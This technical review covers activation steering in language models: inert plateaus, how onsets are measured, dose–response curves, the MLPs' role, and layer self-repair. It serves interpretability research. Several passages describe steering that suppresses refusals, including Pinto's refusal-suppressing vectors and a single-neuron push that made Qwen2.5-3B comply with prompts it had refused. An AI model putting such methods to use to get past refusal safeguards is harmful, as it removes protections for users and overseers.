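An experiment tests a push on a limited set of prompts, and the push may have effects on others. Grant and colleagues built a small ReLU network to show how. At one layer, the activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) makes the network predict class A, as intended, but through a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural activation of either class, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway.

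They then add a second stage that scores A, B and a third class, C, whose score also depends on a context value c from elsewhere in the network. The scores are 0.25, 0.25 and c − 1 with the natural class A activation (1, 0, 1, 0), and 0.25, 0.25 and c − 0.5 with the steered activation. Ties go to A, so for any c below 0.75 the network predicts A with either activation, and the departure from natural activations looks harmless. For c between 0.75 and 1, the network predicts C with the steered activation but still predicts A with the natural one. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Checking every context is infeasible, so they recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and testing whether its effects depend on context.

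Part of the problem in this example is the readout. The predicted class doesn't reveal the hidden unit's activity for any c below 0.75, but the score for C is 0.5 higher in every context, so comparing all the scores would have revealed the change at c = 0. The equivalent in a language model is to compare all the logits as well as the top token.

Whether a push matters can also depend on later text. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a model had to track a state as a series of moves changed it. The experimenters overwrote part of the residual stream at the token that recorded the current state, replacing the true state with a false one. The model then applied the next move to the false state and predicted the result, so the same edit led to different predictions depending on which move came next. Checking only the prediction at the edited token could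 miss the effect of such an edit.

In the same paper, the experimenters once replaced the residual stream vector at the final token with the exact vector from a matched prompt that set up the task correctly. This single replacement had almost no effect. A function vector (a vector that induces a task when added) was similarly ineffective when they scaled it to the size of the natural difference between correct and shuffled prompts. At those sites, the changes that real prompts produce seem to fall inside the inert region. Steering that does work there must do something other than restore the natural activation.

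A push can also be inert at one site in a model and effective at another. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tried to make RWKV-6, a recurrent language model, refuse harmful requests more reliably. They pushed each site by the same fraction of its activation length. Pushing the residual stream left the attack success rate at 47.5%, while pushing the output of one sub-block lowered it to 17.5%. In two other models, they found that such gaps came from where they had estimated the direction, not from where they added it.

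### From one token to a long answer

Most plateau experiments measure the effect on a single prediction, but people who steer models care about whole answers. Under greedy decoding, a generated text of n tokens stays the same exactly when the push leaves the top token unchanged at every step. The inert region for the whole text is therefore the intersection of the regions for the n steps, so it can only stay the same or shrink as the text gets longer. The step where the top token has the smallest lead often determines its size.

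If a push had an independent 0.5% chance of changing each token, a 10-token answer would stay the same 95% of the time and a 200-token answer only 37% of the time. Once one token changes, the model's input is also different for every later token. A differently worded answer can still be correct, though, so accuracy is less sensitive to the push than the exact text is.

In Jones's test of Qwen2.5-7B, greedy accuracy on a multiplication task stayed within 5 percentage points of baseline only when the added vector was at most 1% as long as a typical residual stream vector. A vector of that length turns the activation by at most about 0.6°. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the next-token prediction hardly changed until a random rotation reached about 40°, which moves the activation roughly 70 times as far. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in almost every respect.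 The GPT-2 small experiment applied a random push at one token and measured a single next-token distribution. Jones adds the vector at every token, presumably also in the multiplication test, and measures accuracy, which depends on a whole answer. Applying the same push to one model and measuring both outcomes would show how much of the gap comes from the length of the output.

Long outputs can also change without a deliberate perturbation. Jones ran Qwen2.5-7B on 256 grade-school maths problems with greedy decoding, first in batches of 16 prompts and then in batches of 8. Batch size affects only how the hardware rounds intermediate results, yet 2.3% of the answers changed. That set-up therefore could not test a claim that a push changes fewer than 2% of long answers. In the feedback loops, runs with identical matrix shapes matched to the last bit in all 448 cases Jones checked, so an experimenter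 can remove this source of noise by keeping the batch layout fixed.

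## How is the onset of an effect measured?

Researchers compare flat regions across directions, prompts or models by reducing each response curve to one or two numbers. A curve has a location (where the change happens), a steepness (how quickly it happens) and a height. Some measures of onset give a different value when only the height changes.

### Thresholds, slopes and speed

The simplest method sets a threshold for the readout in advance and records the smallest push that takes the readout past it. Heimersheim and Mendel used a KL divergence of 0.5 for GPT-2 small. This threshold separated pushes toward other real activations from pushes in random directions, though less cleanly than the plotted curves suggested. Heimersheim has since become less confident in that contrast.

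KL divergence is less sensitive to logit changes when the model is confident, so a fixed KL threshold corresponds to different logit changes on different prompts. If two tokens start with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the gap between their logits has to shrink by 6.5 before the KL divergence reaches 0.5. From an even split, a shift of 2.2 is enough. The confident prompt therefore seems to have a plateau three times as long, even if the logit gap changes at the same constant rate in both prompts as the perturbation grows.

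Directions also differ in how much they can change the output at all. Sensitivities differed by up to about 70-fold when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured KL divergence, which is why they gave up a single global threshold and set one for each pair of directions:

T = ½ · min(max R₁(θ), max R₂(θ))

Here R₁(θ) and R₂(θ) are the responses to a rotation by θ toward each direction. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which the response exceeds T. Basing T on the smaller maximum ensures that both curves reach it. But a direction's angle then depends on its partner, and is smaller when the partner is weak, so angles can be compared within a pair but not between pairs.

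Taking the steepest point of a curve as the onset avoids having to choose a threshold. "Maximum slope" has two meanings in this literature. Janiak and colleagues use it for the steepness of d(α)/d(1), while Giglemiani and colleagues use it for the step at which the slope peaks.

Estimates of the slope depend on the spacing of the measurements. With 50 points between 0 and 1, a change that falls entirely between two neighbours gives a slope of 49, whether it is a true jump or just a very steep rise. Noise also inflates a maximum, and dividing by d(1) magnifies that noise when the two outputs are close together. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, use both ends of the path instead:

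d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

where x is the output along the path and A and B are the outputs at its ends. This value always lies between 0 and 1, but very different outputs can share it. Every point equally far from A and B gives 0.5.

The speed that Finlayson and colleagues measure needs no reference output:

speed(θ) = ‖d f(a(θ)) / dθ‖

where a(θ) is the activation after a rotation by θ at fixed length, and f is the run of layers that follows. A peak in speed marks a boundary. Finlayson and colleagues chose circles because straight paths led to very long activations, to which the layers added little more than a constant.

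Speed includes movement that a distance curve misses. If the output moves in a circle around its starting point, the distance curve is flat even though the speed may be high. The slope of the distance curve can never exceed the speed, so low speed is stronger evidence than a flat distance curve that the output has stopped changing. But every uneven speed curve has a peak, so the experimenter still has to decide how high a peak must be to count as a boundary.

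The boundaries Finlayson and colleagues found correspond to changes in behaviour. When they rotated Llama activations along an English–Chinese direction, the model's top token was English in one low-speed stretch and Chinese in the next. They then chose a steering strength for each activation that placed it at the speed minimum on the Chinese side. On web text, this cut the share of non-Chinese tokens from 8.2% with a single tuned strength to 6.6%.

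### One curve, three onsets

Suppose the L2 response to a rotation follows

R(θ) = 200 / (1 + e^(−(θ − 40°)/s))

so that it rises from almost 0 to 200 with its midpoint at 40°. A smaller s makes the rise steeper.

| Criterion | Onset with s = 4° | Onset with s = 8° |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance exceeds 20 | 31.2° | 22.4° |
| Plateau-breaking angle, with a partner that peaks at 100 | 35.6° | 31.2° |
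| Steepest point | 40° | 40° |

Doubling s from 4° to 8° halves the steepness but leaves the midpoint, where the curve is steepest, at 40°. The curve crosses the fixed threshold 9° earlier, which makes the plateau look shorter. If the s = 4° curve rose to 400 with the same shape, it would cross the fixed threshold at 28.2° instead of 31.2°. If the partner direction peaks at 200 or more, T rises to 100 and the plateau-breaking angle is also 40°.

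A fixed threshold is the right choice for measuring how far one can push the residual stream before the output changes by a given amount, while the steepest point of the curve is better for locating a boundary. Onsets from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same criterion or published the whole curves.

### Fitting curves to behaviour

People who steer models usually measure how often a behaviour appears, such as the share of requests that the model refuses. Pharmacologists summarise similar data with a four-parameter logistic curve, which they often write as

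r(α) = r₀ + (r_∞ − r₀) / (1 + (m/α)^k)

where α is the dose, r₀ the response without any dose, r_∞ the level at which the response saturates, m the midpoint and k the steepness. Potency describes where the midpoint lies: a drug with a smaller m is more potent. Efficacy usually means the largest effect a drug can achieve.

Slopes per unit of dose are hard to compare between models because steering strengths have no common unit. *Sharpness characterizes Hill functions* (2026), a mathematical paper on biological responses, avoids this problem by using the largest value of x · r′(x) as its measure. For a curve of the form above that rises from 0 to 1, this value is k/4, whatever unit x is in.

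Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, fitted four-parameter logistic curves to find out whether a steering strength tuned in chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent. The steering vectors either induced or suppressed refusals. Each model received about 200 requests in a plain chat turn, and the same requests inside a loop in which it reasons and calls dummy tools. Pinto required at least five doses in each setting, covering a fourfold range around the midpoint. These are the midpoints for the six cases that passed Pinto's validity checks:

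| Model and aim of steering | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppress refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, suppress refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 |

The agent needed a smaller push than the chat model in four cases and a larger one in Llama. The difference for Qwen2.5-3B was within the margin of error. Of the other five results, Llama's is the least certain, because its confidence interval includes zero under a stricter rule for choosing which doses to fit.

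The saturation levels in the two settings agreed to within 0.013, but Pinto doesn't take this as evidence of equal efficacy, because when a vector suppresses refusal, the curve levels off at zero refusals no matter how many there were to begin with. Pinto therefore measures efficacy separately, by checking whether the output is still coherent at a given dose. In nine of ten curves, the midpoint was clearly below the dose at which coherence had half collapsed.

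Earlier work summarised the transfer from chat to agent as a gain, the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. A gain of 0.5 at one dose could mean that the agent curve reaches the same height as the chat curve but at a larger dose, or that it has the same midpoint and half the height. Measurements at larger doses would distinguish the two, because the gain would climb toward 1 in the first case and stay at 0.5 in the second.

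Pinto recomputed the gain at every dose for five cases, and in each case it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For Llama, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. The gain was nearly the same for Llama at dose 9 (1.00) and Qwen2.5-7B at dose 53 (1.04), although their midpoints had shifted in opposite directions.

Fitted midpoints can also be misleading. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B to refuse as an agent, the response reached 0.995 at dose 30 and fell to about zero at dose 43, where only 1% of the outputs were still coherent. The fitted curve descended and had a midpoint of 37, which made the agent seem to need a dose 20 units higher than the chat model. But the dose at which the response first crossed one half was 3.6 units lower for the agent. Pinto excluded this case. Even in the valid cases, the size of the shift varied up to threefold with the choice of S-shaped function, so Pinto defends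 only its direction.

### Predicting the threshold from geometry

Finding a threshold takes many runs at different strengths. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether the weights of a sparse autoencoder could predict it. For each feature f in the autoencoder's dictionary, they defined

α*(f) = min{α : B(α, f) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

where B is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses. They tried eight positive strengths from 0.25 to 20. Their main predictor was neighbour density, the mean cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary.

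Features in denser neighbourhoods tended to need lower steering strengths. The rank correlation between density and α* was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, −0.29 and −0.51 at two layers of Gemma-2-2B, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC for separating features with α* of at most 3 from the rest was between 0.61 and 0.82. But a regression on density and two other measures explained at most 7% of the variance in log α* on held-out features, so the geometry helps to rank features but is not enough to choose a steering strength.

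The measured values of α* are imprecise partly because the grid of strengths was coarse. In one condition, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold had an α* of exactly 2, 3 or 5. The keyword classifier that counted refusals found only 57.5% of them, so the true values of α* are probably lower. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of the features never reached the threshold.

Khan and colleagues attribute the correlation to overlap between directions, because pushing along one feature also pushes its neighbours. The neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. This supports the explanation, but it also suggests that crowding helps only when the neighbours favour the same behaviour. Khan and colleagues selected all the features for their link to safety-related prompts, so the result may not carry over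 to other behaviours.

Qwen3-8B is an exception because density had no relation to α* among the 98 features that reached the threshold. Across all 113 features the correlation was positive (0.28), because the features that never responded tended to be in crowded neighbourhoods. This is the opposite of the pattern in Gemma.

### Are these phase transitions?

Shinkle and Heimersheim put "phase change" in quotation marks when they describe the jump between plateaus. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) uses "phase transition" for a response in which medium steering strengths made a model worse at using tools and high strengths produced a new, stable behaviour. A continuous curve can also fall and then rise, so this shape is not evidence of a phase transition in the physical sense.

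In physics, a phase transition is a point where some quantity, or one of its derivatives, becomes discontinuous as the system grows without limit. Some transitions also show hysteresis, where the state depends on whether the control parameter reached its value from above or below. In a steered model, a true discontinuity would be a jump in the output that stays the same size however finely the experimenter samples the steering strengths around it. Hysteresis would mean that the same strength gives different outputs depending on whether the experimenter raised or lowered the strength to reach it.

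A single forward pass can't show hysteresis because it keeps no memory of earlier strengths. If the activation functions are smooth, its output also can't jump, apart from rounding and the switching between MLPs in mixture-of-experts models. The 35-billion-parameter model is a mixture-of-experts model, so its output could jump, but measurements at a few widely spaced strengths can't reveal this. In the experiments of Janiak and colleagues, a slope of 10 spreads the change over about five measured points, which is steep but continuous. Their curves got steeper with model size, as they would when approaching a phase transition, but five models with at most 7 billion parameters aren't enough to show that the slope would grow without limit.

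Smooth internal changes can produce abrupt changes in behaviour. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) steered single neurons and modelled the margin by which a model refuses as L₀ − ½|β|t², where t is the dose, L₀ the initial margin and β the curvature. This margin shrinks smoothly and reaches zero at t = √(2L₀/|β|), which is 9.7 for one neuron in Qwen2.5-3B. The model refused all 24 prompts at doses up to 10 and complied with 13 of them at a dose of 50.

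An average can change smoothly even when individual responses change abruptly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, the expected strength of a concept rises continuously with α, but each response is only one sample. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets its threshold where a judge's scores average 30 out of 100, and reports that most individual responses are either on topic or completely derailed. If every on-topic response scored 90 and every derailed one scored 5, an average of 30 would mean that about 71% of responses had derailed. The average curve would then show how the probability of derailing changes, since hardly any individual response would score near the average.

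When a model reads its own output, its earlier outputs can affect its later ones. Jones varies the steering strength in such feedback loops and traces the strengths at which the loop's long-run behaviour changes in kind, for example when a repeating cycle appears or loses stability. These points, called bifurcations, are real qualitative changes even though every pass through the model is smooth. Ordinary text generation also feeds each token back into the model, so an effect could persist after the steering that caused it stops. *Leverage Is Not Reach* tested this by removing the steering, and attributed the persistence it found to the text already generated, not to two stable states at the same strength.

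## Which parts of the network produce the flat stretch?

Plateaus appear only with training, and Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the trained components responsible in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model from 2019. They took pairs of texts that differ only in the last token and recorded the residual stream at that token, early in the model. Then they moved from one text's vector to the other's in small steps, inserting each intermediate vector and running the remaining layers. Vectors in the middle of a straight path would be shorter than those at the ends, so they rotated the direction evenly and changed the length linearly. They measured the output by its relative distance d, which runs from 0 at the first text's output to 1 at the second's.

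Their plots mostly follow two pairs of texts. One pair gives a clear plateau, then a jump, then a second plateau. The other gives a nearly straight line, which makes it a useful control. The findings below rest on very few examples from one old model.

### Every layer sharpens the curve a little

When Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded d after each layer, the ends of the curve became flatter and the middle steeper from one layer to the next. When they kept the readout at the last layer, inserting the vectors earlier gave flatter plateaus. Either result could reflect the number of layers between insertion and readout or something special about the first or last layers. To separate these explanations, they moved the insertion point and the readout together, keeping the number of layers between them fixed. More layers gave sharper plateaus wherever the vectors were inserted. For a given number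 of layers, early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones, but late layers also sharpened it.

No single layer produces the plateau. This fits an earlier result from GPT-2 small, where the contrast between real and random activations disappeared when the perturbation came at the last layer.

### MLPs, attention and normalisation

To find out which part of each layer produces the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze either attention or the MLPs, holding the component's output at its average over all steps of the path. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely.

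Attention could have produced the plateaus, because softmax can also give a flat–jump–flat response. If one token's attention score rises from 4 below the only competing score to 4 above it, its weight goes from 0.02 to 0.98, with most of the change near the middle. Averaging is a crude way to freeze a component, because the average of outputs from both sides of a jump may be a vector that no text would produce. But when Shinkle and Heimersheim applied the same averaging to attention, the plateaus remained, so averaging alone doesn't destroy them.

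The result covers only perturbations at the last token. A perturbation there can change what information attention brings in from earlier tokens, but there are no later tokens for it to affect. Steering changes every token, so attention has more ways to spread or dampen the effect.

Normalisation was another possible cause because it is nonlinear and comes before every MLP. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large without it, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in LayerNorm with a fixed average, which makes the step linear. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model, so they replaced one normalisation step at a time and fine-tuned in between, for 600 training steps in total. The final model had a loss of 2.638 on held-out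 web text, compared with 2.624 for a copy fine-tuned for as long with LayerNorm.

The curves were almost identical without LayerNorm, though slightly less sharp, so plateaus don't require it. Shinkle and Heimersheim caution that the model without LayerNorm was fine-tuned from a normal GPT-2, and that its MLPs may have taken over a role LayerNorm used to play. The fine-tuning could have encouraged this, because it included a penalty that kept the standard deviation similar across tokens. In the ordinary model, the norm of the residual stream shrinks near the boundary, so normalisation probably adds to the steepness there.

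### What happens inside the MLPs at the boundary

Shinkle and Heimersheim computed the Jacobian of each MLP's output with respect to its input at every step of the path, and took its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This norm peaked where the curve jumped, so the MLPs are most sensitive to their input at the boundary. The peak was narrower in deeper layers, but this doesn't show that later MLPs are steeper, because earlier layers had already moved most of the path's points toward one end or the other, leaving only a few near the boundary.

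The Frobenius norm adds up sensitivity in all directions, including those the path doesn't follow. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest measuring sensitivity along the path instead, which would be a more direct test.

Janiak and colleagues compared gates only at the two ends of a path. Shinkle and Heimersheim also counted how many neurons switched on or off at each step, treating a neuron as on if its output was positive, and divided that count by the distance the MLP's input had moved. This density rose moderately at the boundary in most layers and stayed level for the straight-line pair. In deeper layers, the input also moves furthest per step at the boundary, so the raw number of switches must rise even more there. Many of the switches that Janiak and colleagues counted may therefore have happened at the boundary between two stable regions rather than inside them.

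### Why many mild layers make a sharp step

A simple map illustrates how small effects build up. It is not a fit to any model. Let u be the position of the activation between the two texts, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and suppose that every layer moves u to

g(u) = 3u² − 2u³

| Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
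| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.336 | 0.263 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.880 | 0.960 | 0.995 |

A single layer never moves a point by more than 0.10, but four layers move a point that started almost a third of the way along nearly to 0. The slope of g is 6u − 6u², which is 1.5 at u = 0.5. Each layer leaves that point unchanged, so the slopes there multiply, and after four layers the slope in the middle of the curve is 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1.

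The average slope is always 1, so a layer that flattens the ends of the curve must steepen it somewhere in between. This is why plateaus and sharp boundaries appear together.

Real layers steepen the response less than this map does. The steepest curves that Janiak and colleagues found in Qwen2-0.5B had slopes of 10 or more, with 23 layers between the perturbation and the readout. If each layer multiplied the slope by the same factor, a factor of about 1.11 would produce a slope of 10, while a factor of 1.5 would produce one above 11,000.

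The map also shows why freezing the MLPs would remove a plateau. A layer adds its output to the stream, so to move u to g(u) it has to add g(u) − u. For small u this is close to −u, which nearly cancels the displacement. Above u = 0.5 it is positive and moves the activation toward the other text. A frozen MLP adds the same vector wherever the activation is, so it can do neither. In a real model, the position is a vector (with 1,280 entries in GPT-2 Large) rather than a single number, and the midpoints of successive layers may not line up as neatly as they do here.

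### Stretching near decision boundaries

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measured how much a network enlarges a small patch of its input space. For a Jacobian J from the input to a hidden layer, the enlargement is

√det(JᵀJ)

or, when the hidden layer is smaller than the input, the product of J's nonzero singular values (the factors by which J stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular directions). In a 34-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, they moved in a straight line from a picture of a horse to one of a frog. The enlargement was greatest near the point where the predicted class changed, and small near the two real pictures.

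The contrast between the boundary and the real pictures grew from the first block of the network to the last, much as plateaus sharpen with depth in GPT-2 Large. With handwritten digits, simpler networks showed no clear structure until they were trained, so training produced the pattern. There was no such enlargement in the plane between three correctly classified pictures of the same class. This resembles the nearly straight curves between similar prompts.

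Predicting the next token is also a classification task, with the vocabulary as the classes, so it is plausible that language models stretch activation space for the same reason. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that plateau boundaries may separate distinct but related meanings. The two kinds of measurement are not equivalent, though. The enlargement is the product of the singular values, so doubling one and halving another leaves it unchanged, while the Frobenius norm depends mostly on the largest ones.

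The image results also have limits. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues looked only at lines and planes through a space with thousands of dimensions, where the blended pictures are unrealistic. The pattern appeared with one method of training without labels (Barlow Twins) but not clearly with another (SimCLR). They suspect this is because SimCLR normalises its features. The 2026 version of the paper, *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, keeps the main finding under a more cautious title.

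### Ignoring a push and cancelling it

A flat curve of relative distance doesn't show whether later layers leave a push unchanged or cancel it. Suppose the distance between the activations for the two texts grows tenfold between the insertion point and the readout. A push that the layers leave unchanged then accounts for at most about a tenth of the final distance, so the curve looks nearly flat even without any cancellation.

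*Detecting the Disturbance* found that injected vectors decay over depth, which is evidence for cancellation. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) report a related result in *Transformer Dynamics*, which they call preliminary. They moved the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to various points in a space made from its main directions of variation. When they did this in an early layer, the stream moved back toward where it had been, but when they did it in a later layer, the stream moved in a systematic way without returning.

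Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for each layer and multiplied them together. They then calculated the product's effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry most of the response. Across the whole of Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 7 out of 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after. A low effective rank doesn't prove that the network suppresses the other directions, because strongly amplifying a few has the same effect. If a network stretched one direction 100-fold and left the other 4,095 unchanged, its effective rank would be about 20. Jacobians also don't show where a plateau ends.

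*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* provides the most detailed evidence of cancellation between neighbouring layers. It compares the directions of what each layer adds to the residual stream, recorded on about 100,000 tokens of text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly undoes the one before. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The cancellation was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model, and in OLMo 7B it appeared between 5% and 21% of the way through training.

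MLPs seem to do the cancelling. Their outputs pointed partly against those of the preceding attention and MLP, whereas the outputs of different attention layers tended to point in similar directions. When one layer's contribution was scaled by factors from 0 to 2 before it reached the next layer, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the scale. When the contribution was removed entirely, some layers, mostly early ones, added part of it back.

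The cancelling is also selective. The experimenters decomposed the Jacobian of the next layer to see how it responds to the strongest components of the previous layer's output. Many responses clustered near −1, where the layer removes the component completely, and others near +0.5, where it increases the component by half. The experimenters suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, but did not test this.

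Adjacent-layer cancellation can't be necessary for plateaus, because it is absent from the GPT-2 models in which Shinkle and Heimersheim studied them. GPT-2's MLPs may spread their corrections over many layers, so that no two neighbouring layers clearly oppose each other. The experiment also measures how layers respond to each other's normal output, and they may respond differently to a vector that an experimenter adds.

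### Self-repair after ablation

Evidence that later layers compensate for changes predates the work on plateaus. It comes from ablation experiments, which remove a component's output or replace it with its output on other text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the logit of the model's top answer, and late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two effects together made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

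Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. Repair was common but incomplete, though its size varied greatly from token to token and it sometimes more than made up for the loss. They attribute possibly 30% of it to the final normalisation. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream reduces the stream's norm, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. The share seems to depend on the task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), freezing normalisation made the backup components stand out more clearly, so rescaling can't have created them.

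Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the compensating components already oppose the ablated one in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. An ablation tests only one size of change, so they varied the size. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two MLP neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart, and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict.

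Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, with 52 opposing the original neurons and 16 reinforcing them. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted those at two other doses with a median error of at most 9% of each component's range. The responses saturated beyond the range of natural values. The components were chosen for their link to words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of opposing to reinforcing ones may not hold elsewhere.

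Proportional opposition can't produce a plateau by itself. If later components always cancelled 70% of a change, the output would move 30% as far whatever the size of the change, and the response curve would be a straight line with a gentler slope. A flat stretch followed by a jump requires the opposition to weaken or reverse once the change is large enough, as it does at u = 0.5 in the map above. The adjacent-layer correction began to diminish when the experimenters amplified a layer's output more than twofold, which is some evidence of weakening. But nobody in these studies tracked the opposing components along a path that crosses a plateau boundary, which would show whether their opposition weakens or reverses at the same point as the jump.

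## Does the direction of the push matter?

If a model's output changes after a small push in some directions but only after a larger push in others, the difference might show which directions the model uses. The theory of computation in superposition predicts shorter plateaus along feature directions, because a network whose features overlap has to suppress small unwanted components while still responding to real ones. Testing this requires comparing feature directions with an ordinary direction, and several early results depended on how researchers chose the ordinary one.

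### Pushing toward another text

Heimersheim and Mendel pushed each real activation x in two directions, toward the activation of an unrelated snippet of text (x_real − x) and toward one of their covariance-matched random vectors (x_rand − x). GPT-2 small's predictions changed at smaller angles and shorter distances when the push was toward the other real activation.

Their explanation was that a real activation has a limited number of active features, so a push toward one concentrates on those features, while a random push of the same length is spread over many more. They conjectured that a push along a single feature would take effect at an even shorter length, which would make feature directions local peaks of sensitivity. On a map of the directions between one real direction and two random ones, the real direction was indeed the most sensitive, but this map covered only a small part of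 a 768-dimensional space.

A commenter objected that these results would follow in any model that behaves correctly and represents concepts as directions, even without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that superposition might not be the reason, but thought the results still required some kind of error correction.

### Removing what was already there

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Moving a fraction t of the way from x to x_real gives

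x + t(x_real − x) = (1 − t)x + t·x_real

Halfway along, the push has added something new, but it has also removed half of the original activation, which the model was using. Earlier work on sparse autoencoders found that removing an active feature changes the output much more than doubling it does.

Lee and Heimersheim proposed using the difference between two other activations, x₁ − x₂, as the baseline. They call this a mixture. If an activation is a constant b plus a sum of features, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, then

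x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ

The constant cancels, leaving a combination of feature directions, some with a negative sign. Unlike x_real − x, this direction doesn't contain the activation that the experimenter is pushing.

The new baseline was tested on about 2 million tokens of web text by pushing the residual stream halfway through GPT-2 small by up to 101 units. For scale, two real activations at that point are about 82 units apart on average. Directions that subtract the original activation raised the mean KL divergence more than mixtures did. Pushing toward a real activation (x_real − x) had more effect than pushing toward a random one (x_rand − x), which replicates the original result. But a mixture of two real activations had almost the same effect as a mixture of two random ones.

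Both of the original directions contain −x, so the subtraction alone can't explain why one of them was stronger. The gap seems to depend on combining the subtraction with a real target, possibly because the path toward x_real ends at an activation that a text has produced, while x + x₁ − x₂ is artificial whether x₁ and x₂ are real or random. If so, the original experiment measured how quickly an activation crosses into another text's region, which is closer to what Janiak and colleagues measured than to a test of feature directions.

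The size of the correction also depends on how the change in output is measured. In the forum version of their study, Lee and Heimersheim report that for pushes at layer 2, the two kinds of direction differed in KL divergence but hardly at all in L2 distance at the last layer. This is relevant to the results of Giglemiani and colleagues, who used L2 distance. They pushed real activations toward various targets, and all their directions subtract the original activation. They found that the distance to the target affects where the jump occurs. When they scaled the steps to that distance, the gap between their two methods of making artificial targets shrank.

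As in the original experiment, covariance-matched pushes had much more effect than isotropic ones, which are equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so an isotropic push mostly moves along directions in which activations vary little. Any direction that resembles the data will have more effect than an isotropic baseline, whether or not it is a feature.

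### Sparse autoencoders and their errors

A weak baseline, random directions, had also made sparse autoencoders look worse than they were. Earlier in 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with an autoencoder's reconstructions. This raised the KL divergence 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the same distance in a random direction, and Gurnee called the errors pathological.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated the analysis and got the same result with isotropic directions. But the reconstruction errors no longer stood out when compared with mixtures of the same length. The effects were generally close, and nearly identical at layer 6, though at other layers the errors' effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller. So a reconstruction error is about as harmful as a realistic push of the same size.

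Sparse autoencoder errors are partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones.

End-to-end autoencoders give a different curve. They are trained to preserve the model's predictions, and their reconstructions are often far from the original activation. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched these autoencoders' error vectors, the KL divergence stayed low until a length of about 50, then rose steeply. The training penalises only errors that change the predictions, so it probably leaves large errors inside the inert region.

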